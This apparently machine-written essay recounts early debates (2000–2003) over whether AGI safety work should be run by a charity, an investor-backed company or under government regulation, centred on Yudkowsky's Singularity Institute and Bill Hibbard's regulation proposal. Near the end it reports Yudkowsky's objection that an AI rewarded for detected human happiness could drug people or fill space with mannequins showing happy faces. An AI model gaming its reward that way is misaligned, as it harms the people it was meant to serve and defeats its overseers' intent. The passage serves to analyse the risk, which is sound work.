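# Early disputes over for-profit and non-profit funding of AI safety work

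## What was in dispute, and how charities and companies differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. Around the year 2000, a few programmers and futurists, who argued mostly on mailing lists, came to believe that AGI might arrive within a decade or two and that it might be a disaster. They did not have the money to work on it, so they had to decide who should pay and who would own the result. Some wanted a charity supported by donors, others wanted a company backed by investors, and a few thought neither would be safe without government regulation. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic later faced the same disagreement, with far more money at stake.

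In *The Plan to Singularity*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) set out one of the earliest timetables, proposing to build a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He expected wars fought with nanotechnology to threaten human survival, so he wanted the AI to come first. In July 2000 he helped to found a charity, the Singularity Institute, to build it. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his forecast from that year that the institute would succeed in five to twenty years, probably eight to ten. By June 2001 he was treating the AI itself as a danger too.

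Three of Yudkowsky's terms recur in the later arguments. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only while the AI is weak or misinformed, because he did not expect it to stay that way. A seed AI is built to improve its own design. It needs only enough ability to begin, because each round of improvement makes it better at the next. A hard takeoff happens if those rounds go very fast. *Re: Transhumanist Definitions* (Yudkowsky, 2001) put it at hours or weeks, rather than months or decades.

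Together, these ideas made it matter more who funded the work. *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message to the SL4 mailing list, concluded that the work on Friendly AI should be finished by the time a hard takeoff starts. If that is right, nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, and a funder who can hurry the team at the end has power over the outcome for everyone. If AI improves gradually, an owner who releases a flawed system has some chance to fix it, so the choice of funder matters less.

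### Two legal forms

The charity in these arguments is nearly always a US "501(c)(3) public charity", named after the section of the tax code that exempts it. The company is a corporation that sells shares to investors and is often incorporated in Delaware, as many American start-ups are. The first difference is what each may do with a surplus. The IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations* bars any part of a charity's net earnings from going to a private shareholder or individual. The IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* also bars a charity from serving the private interests of its creator or the creator's family. A charity may still pay salaries and finish the year with money left over, but that money has to stay in the charity. If an insider takes an excessive benefit, the IRS can tax that person and the managers who agreed to it. A company may pay its surplus to shareholders,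 who can also profit by selling their shares.

Control of the board differs just as much. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts a corporation's board in charge of its business, and the shareholders elect the board. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains that unless the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders vote on all of them every year, and holders of a majority of the shares may remove any of them with or without cause. A non-profit has no shareholders. Its sitting directors usually choose their successors, and donating does not give a donor a vote.

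According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the directors of an ordinary corporation also owe duties to its shareholders, while those of a charity owe them to the charity's purposes. This difference matters less in court, because under the business judgment rule judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A company's board could therefore postpone a product for safety reasons with little risk from a lawsuit. The greater risk is that shareholders would vote the directors out at the next election.

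A charity can raise money by offering donors a tax deduction and by selling services, as non-profit hospitals and universities do, but unlike a company, it cannot sell shares. Hansmann (1980), in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, argued that the tax exemption is best understood as compensation for this difficulty in raising capital. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in the hope of a profitable sale or stock listing, usually pay over several rounds, as *Risk Seeking Governance* describes. In return they receive board seats and preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack.

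Typically, only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue when a board neglects the charity's purpose. A disappointed donor can usually do little more than complain to the attorney general or stop giving. A company's shareholders can vote and sue. They also have a strong motive to watch the managers, though they do it to protect their money.

That last point, that managers may serve their own interests when no shareholders are watching them, is the standard argument against the non-profit form. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues in reply that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholders' supervision. It cites a study in which 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with roughly 0.2% of non-profit ones. But hospitals have paying patients, so the figures are weak evidence about a laboratory that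 depends on donations.

### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between a charity and a company, but is much closer to a company. Delaware added the form to its law in 2013, so it was not an option in 2000. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

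The law enforces that balance only lightly. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so those people cannot sue. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue, or in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require wider disclosure.

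Critics quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* call the public benefit corporation (PBC) nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already lets directors of ordinary companies consider other people's interests. They have a point, but PBC status makes it harder for shareholders to argue that directors should have considered only profit. Shareholders keep the same power to elect and remove directors.

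| | 501(c)(3) charity | Investor-funded company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a surplus | No private person; it stays in the charity | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Who chooses the board | Usually the sitting directors | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| What the board must serve | The charity's purpose | Shareholders' interests | A balance of shareholders, people affected and a public benefit |
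| Main sources of money | Gifts, grants and sales | Shares and sales | Shares and sales |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Directors and the state attorney general | Shareholders | Shareholders with about 2% or more |

Founders can also combine a charity with a company. A charitable foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and OpenAI later put a company with capped investor returns under a charity.

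### One team, two sources of money

A hypothetical team of ten people is building an AI system and needs $2 million a year. The system is ready in the fifth year, but the team wants to hold it back for twelve months of safety tests, which would cost another $2 million and bring in no income.

Suppose first that the team is a charity. Its board can approve the delay, and if the charity's stated purpose is safe AI, the delay clearly serves it. Donors can't vote the directors out, and they don't lose a return by waiting, but they can withhold money. Foundations usually tie a grant to a particular project, as Yudkowsky noted in 2000, so one that paid for a finished system may decline to pay for a postponed one. He also observed that even institutions that solicit small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. For this team that would be $1.6 million a year. If one donor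 who gives $800,000 stops giving, the team loses 40% of its budget, even though that donor has no legal control over it, and the tests might never take place.

Now suppose the team is a company whose investors expect a sale within ten years. It raises $4 million for 20% of the shares, then $6 million for 25%, and plans to raise $10 million later for another 25%. Together, the three rounds cover ten years of costs. Each round dilutes existing shareholders, so the investors together own 20% after the first round, 40% after the second and 55% after the third.

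Control of the board also tends to shift toward investors. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the directors of 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017. At the first financing, the most common arrangement was a majority of founders and executives, found in 47% of firms. After the second, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie. By the fourth, investors controlled the board in 62% of firms. Smith (2005), in *The Exit Structure of Venture Capital*, found a similar pattern in the contracts of 367 companies, where the early terms lock investors in and later terms give them growing control over when and how they get out.

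In the fifth year, the team has had two funding rounds, and its ability to delay the release may depend on one independent director. The delay also requires the extra $2 million, which would probably come from new shares. According to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), investors customarily hold a veto over new shares that rank equal to or above their own, so they could agree to the money on condition that the release goes ahead. They may also have negotiated a right to make the company buy them out, which the Delaware Code permits. A company without income could hardly pay, so investors would mainly use this right to press for a sale.

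After the third round, the investors could do more. Ewens and Malenko point out that a veto can only block a decision, whereas a board majority can initiate one. A majority can dismiss the chief executive, cut the testing budget or put the company up for sale. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the same influence over senior managers and a possible sale.

The team's own shares also give it a reason not to delay a release. Preferred shareholders commonly receive either the amount they invested or their proportion of the sale, whichever is higher. If a buyer pays $60 million after the third round, the investors take 55%, or $33 million, and the founders and staff take $27 million. If a delay lets a rival get ahead and the price falls to $20 million, the investors take back the $20 million they put in and the team gets nothing. Ten people who began by worrying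 about safety could then lose an average of $2.7 million each by delaying.

Investors' control over start-ups varies over time. Investors controlled the board after the second funding round in 60% of the start-ups first financed in 2003, but in only about 25% of those first financed in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link the change to a larger supply of capital, which let founders bargain harder. They also found that investor control became less likely in industries where cloud computing had cut the initial cost of a start-up. The first disputes about investors therefore took place when investors' terms were comparatively strict, and a sought-after team in a later boom could expect better ones. But the finding about costs suggests a disadvantage for AI developers, because a company that needs more and more capital has to keep returning to investors who can refuse it.

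As a PBC, the same team could defend the delay by citing its public benefit, and a shareholder who sued would probably lose. The investors would keep their vetoes and votes. If the board chose to release the system early, nobody outside the company could use the PBC statute to stop it.

### Funding research and owning AGI

If the ten people in the example instead studied how to make AI safe, published what they found and built nothing that anyone could release, most of the conflict over delay would disappear. But published research gives investors little to own, so a company would have to find something to sell, and its work could shift towards whatever customers want. People in non-profits call this mission drift, and it can also happen to a charity that follows its donors' preferences.

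How to fund safety research is therefore a separate question from how an organisation that builds AGI should be owned. Funding research is mostly about finding steady money that leaves researchers free to choose their problems. Ownership determines who can postpone a release, replace the leaders and keep the profits. An answer that suits one may fail for the other, partly because the sums differ so much. Yudkowsky thought that between $100,000 and $1 million would support one or two projects, an amount a handful of donors could supply. For an institute that could be confident of reaching its goal, he spoke of $100 million to $1 billion or more.

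Early writers seldom separated the two questions, and the organisation they argued about most was meant to do both jobs. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reprints an announcement in which the new charity described its current work as analysing seed AI and Friendly AI. Its long-term purpose was to design, build and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

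## 2000 to 2002: why the Singularity Institute chose to be a charity

Yudkowsky at first wanted investors to pay for the work. In November 1996, someone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life, suggested raising money at Star Trek conventions. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Plan in Advance* that venture capital should fund any serious push for the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, as long as the venture had short-term possibilities. He thought a single rich backer should fund anything purely long-term or "too dangerous for venture capital", and that any other arrangement risked turning the effort into a cult. His example was a corporation that would build AI interfaces for other software, and whose founders would spend their gains on further ventures.

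Three years later he rejected that route. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky put a charity at the centre of a much larger commercial industry. The charity would write a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore, and release both as open source. Companies would build products on top, as they had with Linux. He wanted the first products to be dull tools that helped programmers find bugs. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected the savings alone to attract companies. They would contribute their improvements to the shared code until the charity could build the seed AI itself and run it on rented supercomputers.

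So he had no quarrel with profit as such. He objected to taking investors' money for the core team.

### Three objections to venture capital

His first objection was that a company would take too long. He wrote that founding one requires effort, capital and accepting a 90% chance of failure, but mostly time. The founders would have to build the business and list it on the stock market before they could start on the AI, and by then "the planet will probably have fried".

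Yudkowsky's hurry came from his forecasts about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody changed the pace of work. He guessed 2020 for AI and gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010. For nanotechnology, he had started from a prediction of 2015 by Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea, and moved the date earlier after news of breakthroughs and investment. To come first, AI therefore had to arrive about ten years sooner than he expected. He called the numbers best guesses, but they left no time to spend several years on a business.

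His second objection was that a venture capitalist would probably insist on a proprietary architecture, which only the company's own staff could develop. The project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers, which he thought was a net loss. He also doubted that investors would wait for a real mind when the team could be making "pretty toys".

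Third, he doubted that a venture capitalist would accept the team's aim, however good the likely return. The team wanted to bring about "the end of the human condition", with any profit as a pleasant side effect. Only this objection would still hold if there were plenty of time. He offered no evidence for it beyond his sense of how investors think.

Yudkowsky feared here that investors would delay the AI, not that they would make it unsafe. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly says that its founders set out to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. He did not argue until 2004 that investors' questions would draw a founder's attention away from safety.

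### Where the money would come from

Charitable status gave donors a tax deduction. It also made foundation grants easier to get because, as Yudkowsky understood it, foundations almost always funded only public charities. He planned the institute's growth by the amount of money available rather than by date, and warned that his figures might be off by an order of magnitude.

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
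|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 in legal costs | Charitable status, a board and the ability to apply for grants |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, paid writers, conferences and perhaps a minimal start on the seed AI |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, supporting research and possibly a finish before the nanotechnology deadline |

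To begin, he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years.

He saw that donors could also divert a charity from its main work. If grants were tied to particular projects, the institute might do low-priority research because someone was willing to fund it. He gave the example of an AI tutor to teach children mathematics, which would suit far more foundations than a general AI architecture would. He wanted to build one eventually, but building it first would be "a genuine change of focus" that delayed the main work and made failure more likely, so he kept it as a last resort. He preferred individual donors, who could let the institute spend their money on whatever mattered most, and he hoped to find at least one rich enough to end the worry about funds.

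He also allowed for companies alongside the charity. One, jokingly named Crimson Headgear Inc., would sell CDs and technical support for the free Flare language. Others could offer training or consulting. Only projects that led directly to the Singularity had to be open source, so a private company could sell the mathematics tutor as closed software. These businesses might ease some of the strain on the institute and make some of its supporters rich. Eric Raymond, a well-known advocate of open source, owned 0.3% of a Linux company that had recently gone public, making his share worth $36 million. But a support company could not start until people were using Flare, and Yudkowsky warned that the project would probably fail if its members turned their efforts to business.

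### The board he feared

In the Plan, the worst outcome Yudkowsky described for the institute came from its own board, not from investors. In his "nightmare scenario", the engineers have a working seed AI and are almost ready to run it when they tell the board. The directors are funders who "thought the Singularity sounded cool" but never adjusted to it emotionally, and now they lose their nerve. They might also meddle in the design and demand unworkable rules like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A board like that could do damage much earlier, for example by stopping all AI research in favour of uploading (copying human minds into computers).

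He believed California law limited a charity's staff to 49% of the board seats, so he could not fill the board with engineers. He considered a clause in the charter that would give the decision to whoever knew most about the AI, but thought an immature board would cause trouble long before the decision had to be made. So he tried to make it possible for the engineers to leave. The code would be public, and their contracts would let them resign together without penalty and continue the work elsewhere. The institute would publish its accounts, and he wanted it to publish everyone's salary too. Departing staff could take private information such as contact lists, perhaps if ten or more people jointly requested it. The board would keep its ordinary power over pay, but the engineers could threaten to leave if it seriously interfered. They would still need at least one major funder to follow them,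 especially if they had to rent a supercomputer.

People now tend to want close to the opposite from the board of an AI developer. In the example of the ten-person team, the charity's board could approve another year of safety tests, but under Yudkowsky's scheme a team that disagreed could find another backer and release the system anyway. He trusted the engineers because he thought somebody who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". But people can understand a system well and still be wrong about what it will do, and these engineers would have been racing to meet a deadline that they thought human survival depended on.

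### Founding, and a change of plan

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute by Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) to 27 July 2000. Large parts of the Plan were out of date within weeks. Yudkowsky added a note explaining that he now understood seed AI better and might be able to build it with fewer resources, so the AI industry might not be needed. The institute had dropped its plan to use an open-source method, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Most of his advice on how to set up an institute was also obsolete, since one now existed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

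The change removed one of Yudkowsky's objections to investors. He had complained that they would insist on a small team with private code, and the institute now wanted the same thing. In a July 2001 message to the Extropians list, he explained the change by arguing that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building, as they did with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. He also argued that it is hard to attract volunteers before there is running code that does something interesting, and that a general AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. The early work, he added, would need a very close team.

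His remedy for a bad board also became weaker, because engineers who resigned could no longer count on having public code to take with them. He did not propose a substitute in the note. But a cheaper project was easier to fund with donations, so the charity was more realistic than it had been in January.

When the tax exemption came through in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, invited donations by cheque or PayPal.

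The institute kept Flare after the change of plan and formally launched it in July 2001. The Singularity Institute (2001) described it as the first "annotative" programming language. Programs and their data would both be in XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. A programmer or another program could attach new information to any element without breaking the rest. The institute hoped this would help an AI inspect and alter its own source code. Flare had an open-source licence, and its leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, answered only to the institute's board. The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August, but already thought the AI programmers would probably have to begin in Python instead.

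### "The interim product would become the company"

In January 2002, a member of the Extropians list who wrote under the name Reason thought the institute was missing an obvious source of income. Reason pointed out that in other fields, five developers could spend four months and $250,000 on software that sold for $500,000. Achieving the full vision took years, but early versions brought in money along the way. Reason suggested that an AI team could likewise license a useful component, hire out its members as consultants, or sell a book or newsletter.

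Yudkowsky replied on 4 January that AI was qualitatively harder than an ordinary programming task, and that otherwise somebody would have reached the Singularity in the early 1990s. He said the institute could have set up Flare as a for-profit venture, and that he had half a dozen good ideas for companies unrelated to AI.

He then made an argument that is not in the Plan's passage on venture capital. He said the team did not dare build a good, profitable product, because that could easily be worse than building a bad one. If a bad product failed, the team could go back to its real work, but a good one that sold would need improvements and support, which would take up the time of the people who meant to build an AI. He quoted the saying "Life is what happens while you are making other plans" and predicted that the interim product would become the company's main business.

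He made an exception for what he called a genuine spin-off. If AI research happened to produce something useful, the institute could hand it to new programmers while the original team continued its research. The danger, in his view, was making the easier product the core team's main job. He argued from his own experience, saying that only working directly on the Singularity had got him anywhere in life and that he had wasted his time whenever he did something else in the name of practicality. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, but a product could plausibly divert any small team that cannot afford to hire a second one.

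Reason was not persuaded. He argued that if the space programme could produce non-stick frying pans, AI development could surely produce something saleable along the way. Yudkowsky agreed the next day that there could be comparatively quick spin-offs, but he could think of none that was quick by the standards of an average programming project.

Yudkowsky put the ordinary failure rate for start-ups at 95%, up from the 90% he gave in 2000, and said that even a very good idea would have at most a 50% chance of success. Reason, who had worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought the 95% applied to everybody, because success depended largely on things the founders could not control. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, and said that 50% was a theoretical maximum, not his estimate for any idea he had. Neither gave a source for the failure rate.

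The last part of Yudkowsky's argument was that a possible "horrendous time crunch" ruled out starting with a company. When he first became interested in the subject, he had expected the Singularity in 2030. If he still did, he wrote, he might be more inclined to start a company, because there would be time to list it, sell the shares and use the proceeds to set up a foundation that ran its own research. If the company failed, there would be time to try again with a non-profit.

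### The same choice under two deadlines

A simple calculation shows how much depended on the date. Suppose the founders start a company in January 2002, do no AI work while they run it, and need seven years to sell it. Seven years is illustrative but not extreme, since Yudkowsky (2002), in *Incrementalism in venture capital*, thought a project had to succeed within four to six years to get venture funding, and the founders would also need time to raise the money and arrange the sale.

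A sale in January 2009 leaves one year for the AI if the deadline is January 2010, and 21 years if it is January 2030.

The alternative is to work on donations from the start, which gives eight years of poorly funded work before 2010, or 28 before 2030. Founders whose company fails can still return to donations for the remaining time. Whether the company is the better bet depends on F, the number of poorly funded years it takes to match one well-funded year. With a 50% chance of success and a 2010 deadline, one year remains after the company, so the founders can expect 0.5 × F from a sale plus 0.5 × 1 after a failure. The total exceeds eight only if F is more than 15. With a 2030 deadline, 21 years remain, so 0.5 × 21 × F plus 0.5 × 21 has to exceed 28, and an F of about 1.7 is enough.

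The other rows of the table use the 5% success rate that Reason thought realistic and account for the chance that successful founders never return to AI because the product has become their focus.

| Chance that the company succeeds | How often successful founders return to AI | F needed, 2010 deadline | F needed, 2030 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | 15 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Half the time | 30 | 3.3 |
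| 5% | Always | 141 | 7.7 |
| 5% | Half the time | 282 | 15 |

Under the 2010 deadline, starting the company is a poor choice in every row. Even in the most favourable row, research would have to become fifteen times faster to justify it. Yudkowsky's middle stage had 10 to 100 times the money of his short-term stage, but research seldom speeds up in proportion to its budget. Under the 2030 deadline, a talented team with a good idea should probably start the company, even if half of all successful founders never return to AI work. For a team with ordinary start-up odds, it is unclear whether starting the company is the better choice.

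The interim-product argument does not depend on the date in the same way. If half of the successful founders stay with the product, F doubles under either deadline. That makes a company less attractive, but doesn't rule one out with 28 years available and even odds of success. Yudkowsky's case against a company in 2002 therefore rested mainly on his timeline, as he more or less said himself.

### Donors and deadlines

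The calculation favors the charity in assuming that donations will continue. In November 2002, ten months after the exchange with Reason, Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer support the institute financially. They had been paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship. He attributed the decision to their personal finances, and both stayed on the board.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, wrote that the fellowship paid $24,000 a year and that the couple had also given him rent-free housing on property they owned. He thought replacing both would take about $32,000 a year. Another major donor had covered four months. After that he would live on his savings and then, if necessary, look for a job that left him some energy for AI, an outcome he would count as a failure. Because he was also a director, the institute would pay him only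 from gifts that donors had specifically released for the fellowship, which was its own rule and not a legal requirement.

He had little hope of getting money from the big foundations, because most had narrow interests, slow funding cycles, and committees of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He asked instead for small foundations where one or two founders could decide quickly, though he thought an individual donor was the most likely source. In 2000 he had worried that a charity's directors would lose their nerve at the moment of success. By 2002 the directors who had funded his post still supported the work but had run out of money for it.

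In January 2002, Flare still needed volunteer programmers, and Yudkowsky wanted a prototype or a white paper before seeking publicity. The institute cancelled the project in 2003, according to Timelines. It could drop an unfinished tool easily because it had no customers or shareholders, which is some reason to keep such a project inside a charity. But even as a charity, the institute had put effort into something other than the AI.

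By 2010, no one had built a seed AI and no nanotechnological war had occurred. Timelines records that the institute had by then changed the purpose on its tax forms from creating a Friendly AI to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI, supporting research and improving humanity's chances of survival. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Yudkowsky's early forecasts as part of a pattern of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

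The 2030 deadline was therefore a much better guide than the other one. Founders who sold a company in 2009 would have had more than a decade to spend the money on AI research. But at the odds Reason gave, they would probably have had no company to sell and would have been looking for donors in 2009.

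## 2003: Bill Hibbard's argument that owners will set the AI's values

Yudkowsky had assumed that the people who built an AI would choose its values, whether donors or investors paid for the work. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that whoever owned the computers would choose them instead, and that only government regulation could protect everyone else. He made this argument in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), a message he sent to the SL4 and AGI mailing lists on 9 May.

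Congress had just begun to touch on the subject. A month earlier, the House Science Committee had held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. Brad Sherman, a California congressman, then sponsored an amendment that added the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" to the research covered by a nanotechnology bill, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. Hibbard had watched members of the SL4 list discuss testimony before Sherman's committee, and he thought they saw regulation mainly as interference with their research.

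### The passages he attacked

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI regulation from Congress would be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on what he called an existing force. He expected that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were also the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI.

He gave several reasons for distrusting regulation. He said people who proposed rules for AI always seemed to want some "unbreakable" feature, like Asimov's laws, because absolute rules are comforting. Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is built from self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. A review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the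 board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects.

A passage in the same document supports Hibbard's argument. Yudkowsky allowed that differences in funding might matter more than differences in researchers' intelligence. In that case, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He expected a careful project to lose little speed, because making an AI Friendly should take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work. But with vast computing power, a project that skipped this step would win. He thought humanity might get through that situation with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

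### From the price of computers to a regulator

Hibbard thought of intelligence as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. What an AI will try to do then depends mostly on what its makers reward, which he called its reinforcement values. His argument runs as follows:

1. The most powerful AIs will run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.
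2. Individual researchers will have the breakthrough ideas, and many will want AI to serve everyone. Wealthy organisations will get the ideas anyway. Researchers will publish them, sell them or develop them for hire, or a government will seize them and forbid publication, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.
3. The organisations, and not their researchers, will decide what the AI is rewarded for. Companies will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
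4. Only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, can make them protect everyone's interests. It will need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, as governments already do for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

He added that the institute's guidelines for AI developers would not restrain an owner. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strict definitions and left programmers or the AI to decide what they meant. A company could therefore follow the guidelines while defining the words to suit itself.

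Hibbard's argument raises a problem for both sides of the funding dispute, although he was not writing about fundraising. A charity's purpose binds its own board and staff, but not a company that reads its papers or hires its programmers, and the institute had published *Creating Friendly AI* so that other projects would use it. A company with well-meaning founders is no better off, because it can afford the computer only by becoming a wealthy organisation or selling to one.

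If the law required twelve months of tests, the ten-person team from the earlier example could hold back its system without losing the market to a rival, as long as the regulator could enforce the law against the rival too. Neither for-profit nor non-profit status can give the team that protection.

### Conflict of interest or accident

Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values could also give it a fair set that represented the whole species. He found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. He described rivals for control of an AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit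 suicide", because an owner who tried to build in such goals without that understanding would get an AI that did something else entirely.

He answered the claim that researchers would sell their ideas by saying, "SIAI is a nonprofit, and I am not for sale at any price." His answer addresses purchase but not copying or seizure, and he acknowledged that he controlled only his own choices.

He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He thought that with enough computing power, people who did not understand intelligence might produce an AI by brute force, but that nobody could produce Friendliness that way.

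Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory.
- There will be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no single "first" AI.
- Giving an AI whatever morality its makers want is easy.
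- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Officials can identify choices on which owners and the public disagree, and those disagreements matter more than the owners' greater competence.

Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never said "short-term" or called safe AI easy. He did not think regulation guaranteed safety, but he thought unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without it. He expected powerful organisations to learn the essential algorithms, because nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long. He answered doubts about officials' competence by pointing out that the public already expected them to judge whether nuclear plants were safe. He warned that an AI built to maximise profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a great many people.

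Much of the disagreement was about whether an owner could make an AI pursue the owner's goals. If so, the conflict of interest Hibbard described is real; otherwise, competence matters more than motive. Even then, ownership would matter a good deal, because the owner decides how much time and money the team can spend on avoiding an accident, and an owner in a hurry is dangerous in either case.

Yudkowsky's weakest claim was that people capable of building a Friendly AI would not fight over it. He reasoned that they would find a way to cooperate because they would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. But understanding the dilemma does not remove the temptation to betray. Two laboratories can both see that a race is dangerous and still race, because neither trusts the other to stop.

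### How fast the change would come

The discussion went on for weeks. On 23 May, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building a system called Novamente, suggested that the key point was the speed of the transition. Some participants expected a hard takeoff, set off by a radical insight in one project, and others a soft takeoff, a gradual approach to true AI that would leave time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards available in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute said applied to a hard one. He himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that very reassuring.

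Hibbard largely accepted this. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away and the Singularity years or decades after that, because even a very capable machine would need long experience to use its intelligence well. He did not want regulation yet because he thought it would be counterproductive while nobody was close to real intelligence. He expected the public to demand action once machines began to surprise people. Politicians would then either regulate AI or ban it, though he thought a ban was technically impossible.

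He also tried to answer the objection that rules would slow down law-abiding projects and let an outlaw win. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project might have an enormous budget. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem", and he hoped that democracies would learn to work together in time.

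### A draft law

On 26 May, Yudkowsky issued a challenge to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said every previous advocate of AI regulation had failed it. Three days later Hibbard proposed a rule, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> mathematical operations per second, 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he used as an illustration. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that algorithm would supply the AI's reward. Learning systems with no prospect of becoming intelligent could apply for exemptions.

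He described two ways to enforce it. Under the stricter, only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could develop these machines. Powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, or would contain a mechanism that shut them down if someone linked too many together without a certificate. Police would cultivate informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. The looser would also license private projects. Inspectors would sit inside each design team, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

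Yudkowsky immediately objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness rule by drugging people, or by filling space with "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins that displayed the right expressions. The system would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace the humans, so no earlier test would expose the mistake. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn what happiness involves, such as family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

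The reply misses the point of Yudkowsky's objection. He accepted that the AI would understand what people meant by happiness, but doubted that it would care if its reward came from something that merely resembled happiness in the training examples. By June 2006, Hibbard had repudiated a statement in his 2001 paper that recognition of human emotions should be hard-wired, and wanted the AI to keep learning it from people, though he still defended long-term human happiness as the basic value. A law based on his first version would have made every developer use a method that he abandoned within three years, which is much what Yudkowsky had feared from Congress.

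Yudkowsky also objected to letting voters decide at all. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote on 29 May, adding that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people. Yudkowsky may have been right about Congress, but that was no reason to trust whoever owned the largest computer.

### The premises in 2026

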